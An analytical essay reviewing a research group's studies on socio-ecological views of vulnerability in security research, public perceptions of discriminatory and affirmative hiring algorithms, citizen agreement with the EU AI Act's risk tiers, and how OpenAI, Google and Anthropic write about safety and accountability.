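Researchers often begin a study like Deng's by naming a vulnerable population and collecting its members' experiences. *Beyond "Vulnerable Populations"* (Tang, Lima and colleagues, 2025), led by Tang with Zou as last author, criticizes this approach, drawing mainly on security and privacy research. It argues that a single label hides differences among the people it covers and can miss the social conditions that put them at risk. The label may also reinforce stereotypes and mark people as different.

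They propose studying the situations, relationships and structures that make people vulnerable, using an adapted version of ecological systems theory. The psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner developed that theory to explain how people's surroundings, from family to institutions and culture, shape their development. If a retired man loses his savings to a fake investment, a researcher who starts from his age might design a class for older people. A researcher who starts from his surroundings would also ask whether his pension is too small to live on, whether he has anyone to consult, and whether his bank could have delayed the transfer. The answers might help a younger person with the same problems.

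Zou, Sun and colleagues had earlier asked a similar question, whether old age is the main reason for older people's privacy problems, in *Cross-Contextual Examination of Older Adults' Privacy Concerns, Behaviors, and Vulnerabilities* (2024). They found that older people are a very mixed group, in which some tech-savvy members look out for others, and that many of the factors behind vulnerability had little to do with age.

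The general objection predates the group's work. As *Situating Vulnerability* (2026) recounts, Luna argued in 2009 that research ethics should replace fixed labels with "layers" of vulnerability, which come and go with a person's circumstances. Gilson added in 2014 that calling a group vulnerable can place the problem in its members' bodies or identities rather than in the relations that expose them to harm. Tang and colleagues contribute a way to apply such ideas to the design and study of technology.

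Researchers still have practical reasons to name groups. They need to decide whom to invite, and a community center can find people over 50 much more easily than people with a particular mix of money worries and loneliness. The EU's Horizon research program also asks applicants whether their project involves "vulnerable participants" and, if so, what extra safeguards it will have, according to *From Vulnerable Data Subjects to Vulnerabilizing Data Practices* (2026). Dropping group names would also carry a risk. According to *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), if everyone is vulnerable, it is easy to overlook those who need specific protection, but singling out groups can create harmful labels.

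The group's studies suggest a partial solution, which is to use a label to find people but not to explain their problems. The Ghana study comes close to this, because Tweneboah and colleagues call people in developing regions at-risk users but trace the danger to missing power lines, expensive transport and dependence on helpers. Anyone who has to leave an unlocked phone with a repair shop faces some of the same risks.

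The fraud study only partly fits the socio-ecological view. Deng and colleagues matched their scams to particular worries about money and health, as that view would recommend. But they also attribute older people's risk to cognitive decline and an overly trusting nature. They define "older adults" as people aged 50 and over, and more than half of their participants were in their fifties. This shared label makes it easy to miss that a 52-year-old and an 82-year-old may need quite different help.

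For some groups, the label gives designers information they need. Deaf people may need advice in sign language, and they can't use a security check that works only by sound. A study that left out the word "deaf" to avoid a stigma would be less useful to them. Tang and colleagues make a stronger case against treating a label as the explanation than against using one at all. They support their alternative by reinterpreting existing research, mainly on older adults, but have not yet shown that it leads to better tools. One test would be to design a protection around a situation, such as handing an unlocked phone to someone else, and see whether it works equally well for survivors of partner violence, villagers in Ghana and customers of a repair shop.

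## Studies of public views of AI and of companies' language about safety

The argument that social conditions put people at risk also applies to AI. An algorithm that learns from decades of biased decisions can repeat the bias even if its designers didn't intend it to. Since 2025, Zou's group has studied what ordinary people think of such systems, whether they agree with the European Union's rules for AI, and how AI companies write about safety. Gabriel Lima led the surveys, and Ankolika De, a visiting doctoral student, led the study of company language. Zou was last author on all of these studies.

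### A hiring algorithm that discriminates

Researchers usually try to make algorithms fairer with statistical adjustments, such as making errors equally common in each racial group. Critics object that this ignores the history behind the unequal results. In *Lay Perceptions of Algorithmic Discrimination in the Context of Systemic Injustice* (2025), Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues asked whether hearing about that history changes how people judge a biased algorithm.

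The 716 participants, all U.S. residents, read about a company that uses an algorithm to score job applicants. In the scenario, an investigation finds that Black applicants get lower scores than white applicants with similar qualifications. Some participants first read two paragraphs about racial discrimination in hiring. The explanation of the algorithm also varied. One group got none, another read that the algorithm learns from past human decisions, and a third also read that it would repeat any bias in those decisions.

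Participants mostly viewed the algorithm negatively. Their average ratings of its fairness and trustworthiness were between −1.41 and −1.28 on a scale from −3 to 3. Overall, neither the history nor the explanation changed these ratings.

When the researchers separated white participants from everyone else, they found that the history had opposite effects on the two groups. White participants who had read it rated the fairness of the scores at −1.59 on average, compared with −1.32 for those who hadn't. Among the other participants, the average was −1.17 for those who had read it and −1.56 for those who hadn't. Information about racism in hiring seems to have made people from minority groups slightly more tolerant of an algorithm that discriminated against Black applicants.

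Lima and colleagues suggest that reminding people of biased human recruiters can make an algorithm look objective by comparison. That would make sense for applicants who expect a human to treat them worse, but only 127 of the 344 people in the minority group identified as Black, so most were judging discrimination against someone else. The researchers report consistent results with finer racial categories. The shift was modest, and both groups still thought the algorithm unfair.

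The explanations made people more likely to believe that algorithms repeat human bias but had little effect on their attitudes. The study's design may be partly responsible. Before rating the algorithm, everyone read that it discriminated, so explaining the cause may have added little.

The same four researchers also asked about "affirmative" algorithms, which deliberately favor historically disadvantaged groups. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,193 people in total, one about hiring and one about bail. Participants of all political leanings and racial groups approved of algorithms that treat everyone equally and condemned those that favor the privileged.

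Participants disagreed about affirmative algorithms. For hiring, liberals rated them as highly as equal treatment, while conservatives rated them as poorly as discrimination. For bail, racial minorities and the racial majority split in the same way. Part of the disagreement was about who, if anyone, is disadvantaged. Telling participants that past decisions had been unjust did not change their opinions of affirmative algorithms, so information alone seems unlikely to resolve the disagreement.

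### Public opinion and the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sorts AI systems into three tiers by the risk they pose to health, safety, fundamental rights and values such as democracy. Lima's next survey covered 48 systems from these tiers.

| Tier | What the Act does | Example from the survey | Systems in the survey |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unacceptable risk | Bans the system | Inferring students' emotions during class | 10 |
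| High risk | Sets mandatory requirements, such as risk management and human oversight | Deciding which employees get promotions | 26 |
| Minimal risk | Encourages voluntary standards | Summarizing books | 12 |

Some systems also have transparency requirements, such as telling people they are dealing with an AI. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which the survey left out.

The bans have applied since February 2025. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which would simplify how the Act works in practice but keep its risk-based approach. Much of the detail is in guidelines and technical standards, which officials and standards bodies were still writing when the study appeared in April 2026.

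In *Do Citizens Agree with the EU AI Act?*, Lima, Gasiola and colleagues (2026) tested whether the public's view of AI risk matches the Act's. Two of the researchers drafted a list of 158 possible systems. The two with a legal background assigned each system to one of the Act's risk tiers, and the team dropped any that the Act doesn't clearly classify.

The survey ran in Germany, France, Spain and the United States. Each participant read one-sentence descriptions of four systems, chosen at random from the 48. For each system, they rated the risk to 13 rights and values, from 0 (no risk) through 3 (moderate) to 6 (extreme). They then chose whether to ban the system, regulate it "in some way" or leave it unregulated. The paper's abstract gives 1,421 participants and its methods section 1,413. The number analyzed was almost certainly 1,413, because the four national samples add up to that total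 and the main analysis covers 5,652 responses, four per person.

Average risk ratings across the systems ranged from 2.57 for the environment to 3.76 for the protection of personal data. Ratings differed little between tiers, and the largest gap between the banned and minimal-risk systems was 0.67 points, for the right to liberty. Lima and colleagues would have expected ratings of around 6 for the banned systems and between 0 and 2 for the minimal-risk ones if people had seen risk as the Act does.

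Opinions about regulation were similar across the tiers too. The regression results in the paper imply these average answers:

| Tier | Ban | Regulate in some way | Leave unregulated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unacceptable risk | 17.6% | 77.0% | 5.4% |
| High risk | 13.6% | 80.2% | 6.2% |
| Minimal risk | 8.5% | 80.9% | 10.6% |

About a quarter of respondents wanted to ban a system that alters a face in a political advertisement to influence voters, though the Act prohibits it. Answers differed little between the four countries, which surprised the researchers because the United States and the EU approach AI regulation differently.

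Lima and colleagues read the results as possible support for minimum rules that cover all AI. They point to the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which sets basic duties for all processing of personal data and adjusts the details to the risk. A 2020 European Commission consultation offers some independent support. Only 39% of citizens agreed with limiting mandatory requirements to high-risk systems, compared with 55% of businesses. That question was more direct than the survey's, but the 406 citizens who responded had chosen to take part.

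The researchers also concede a rival explanation, that people know AI can be risky but can't tell one system's risks from another's. The short descriptions left out many details, so participants may have pictured quite different uses of the same system or answered cautiously.

The risk ratings support this explanation. The minimal-risk systems include movie recommenders, book summarizers and coding assistants, which seem unlikely to affect anyone's trial. The published figures imply that people still gave this group an average of more than 2 out of 6 for risk to a fair trial. Each participant gave 52 risk ratings, and someone who was tired or unsure could have stayed near the middle of the scale. "Regulated in some way" was also the middle option. People were somewhat more likely to want a ban when they saw more risk, but even the strongest link was weak. One extra point of risk to equal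 treatment went with about two percentage points more support for a ban.

The low support for bans is also weaker evidence than it seems. The Act prohibits some practices because of the harm they cause, but the researchers left harm out of their descriptions to avoid pushing people toward a ban. For example, the Act prohibits AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities in ways likely to cause significant harm, while the survey described a much milder-sounding system that infers someone's income to show them political advertising.

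The survey is good evidence that most people want some rules for AI, including everyday AI. It is much weaker evidence that they reject the tiers, because participants did not have to choose between tiers and common rules for everything. A participant who wanted a book summarizer "regulated" might have meant the full list of high-risk requirements or just a warning label. Participants also may not have known that the GDPR applies to any system that processes personal data. The questionnaire included statements about different ways to regulate AI, and the answers to those would have been more useful here, but the paper does not report them.

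After the paper won the CNIL/EHESS award, Frederike Zufall, one of the legal scholars on the team, raised an idea that the survey hadn't tested. In a statement published by Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, she asked whether future regulation should depend on other, potentially technical, characteristics of AI systems instead of risk tiers.

### How AI companies write about safety

People who want to know how risky a chatbot is may turn to the company that made it. In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) used critical discourse analysis to examine 75 documents from the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. This method involves reading texts closely to see how their language establishes authority and assigns responsibility.

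They chose the three companies because many people use their chatbots. They left out Microsoft, whose documents mostly addressed other businesses. For each company, they used Google to search its website for seven words, including "safety", "harm", "trust" and "accountability", and collected the top 25 results. They excluded marketing, duplicates and anything by outside authors. The final set, complete by July 2025, contained 38 blog-style updates, 28 opinion pieces and nine help or research documents.

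De read a random selection of the documents and drafted codes, or labels, for what they discussed, such as "Developer Responsibility" and "Enforcement Limitations". De and Lima refined the codes over several rounds in which they independently coded the same documents. De then applied the codes to the whole set. Other codes covered how the companies wrote, including their use of metaphors. Finally, the three researchers looked for patterns across the documents, including what the companies left out.

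They mainly argue that the companies share out responsibility for safety but leave accountability unclear. They use "responsibility" for forward-looking duties, such as testing models and reporting misuse, and "accountability" for the obligation to explain and justify harm that a model has caused. Google writes that "getting AI right requires a collective effort", and the companies assign parts of that effort to users, governments and civil society. OpenAI states in its charter, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". Courts can normally enforce a fiduciary duty, for instance when a trustee misuses a client's money, but humanity as a whole can't sue.

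These examples fit the claim, but others can be read differently. De and colleagues treat Anthropic's request for narrowly targeted regulation as resistance to constraints, although Anthropic urges governments to act promptly in the same document. They also argue that comparisons with nuclear power and aviation help legitimize the companies' authority. But government inspectors can shut down a power station or ground an aircraft, so these comparisons could also support much tougher outside regulation.

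Google also recommends that governments change the general rules on liability only after thorough research shows that existing contract and other laws have failed. This leaves an injured person with an uncertain court case, but it is still an answer to the question of who decides. De and colleagues quote no promise to compensate people for a particular kind of harm, which would be stronger evidence against the claim.

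The choice of documents probably made accountability look even less clear, because half of them were blog posts, and companies tend to deal with liability in contracts, terms of service and court filings. The study also doesn't compare AI companies with another industry, so it can't show whether they are vaguer than, say, car manufacturers. Some of the quotations date from years before ChatGPT, including those from OpenAI's 2018 charter and a 2019 Google paper that De and colleagues quote repeatedly. They acknowledge that their readings are interpretive and don't generalize, and that companies' language changes quickly.

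Company practice has also changed: in late 2026, more than a year after De and colleagues finished collecting documents, Anthropic and OpenAI announced arrangements for outside assessors. This makes it harder to argue that the companies let internal committees judge their safety work. The arrangements do less for accountability, because an assessor can report a fault without deciding who is responsible for the harm or who must pay for it. The study's central claim still seems right about what the companies had published by mid-2025, but the study can't establish what they would owe an injured person in court.

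De and colleagues propose a toolkit to teach people to read such documents critically, by spotting recurring metaphors and asking who is accountable. They also call on researchers to examine their own ties to industry, including conference sponsorship. That advice applies to Zou's group, which has had a Google grant for research on scams, although the German Research Foundation partly funded the study of company language.

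### Talks and teaching on AI

Zou's public positions on AI come mainly from these papers, and she shares them with her co-authors. Her May 2026 CV lists responsible AI as a research area, alongside HCI and computer security and privacy. It also lists a workshop paper with her doctoral student Guanming Shi on explainable AI for detecting financial crime. She taught her AI ethics course at Ruhr University with Lima.

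In 2026 Zou gave an invited talk, "AI: Good, Evil, or Both?", at a workshop on AI security and privacy in València. Its subtitle refers to the interplay between public perceptions of AI and narratives about it. Her group's published studies have examined the two separately. Lima measured opinions and De analyzed company texts, but neither tested whether the texts influence the opinions. An experiment could test this by having some participants read a company's safety page before rating the risks of its chatbot.
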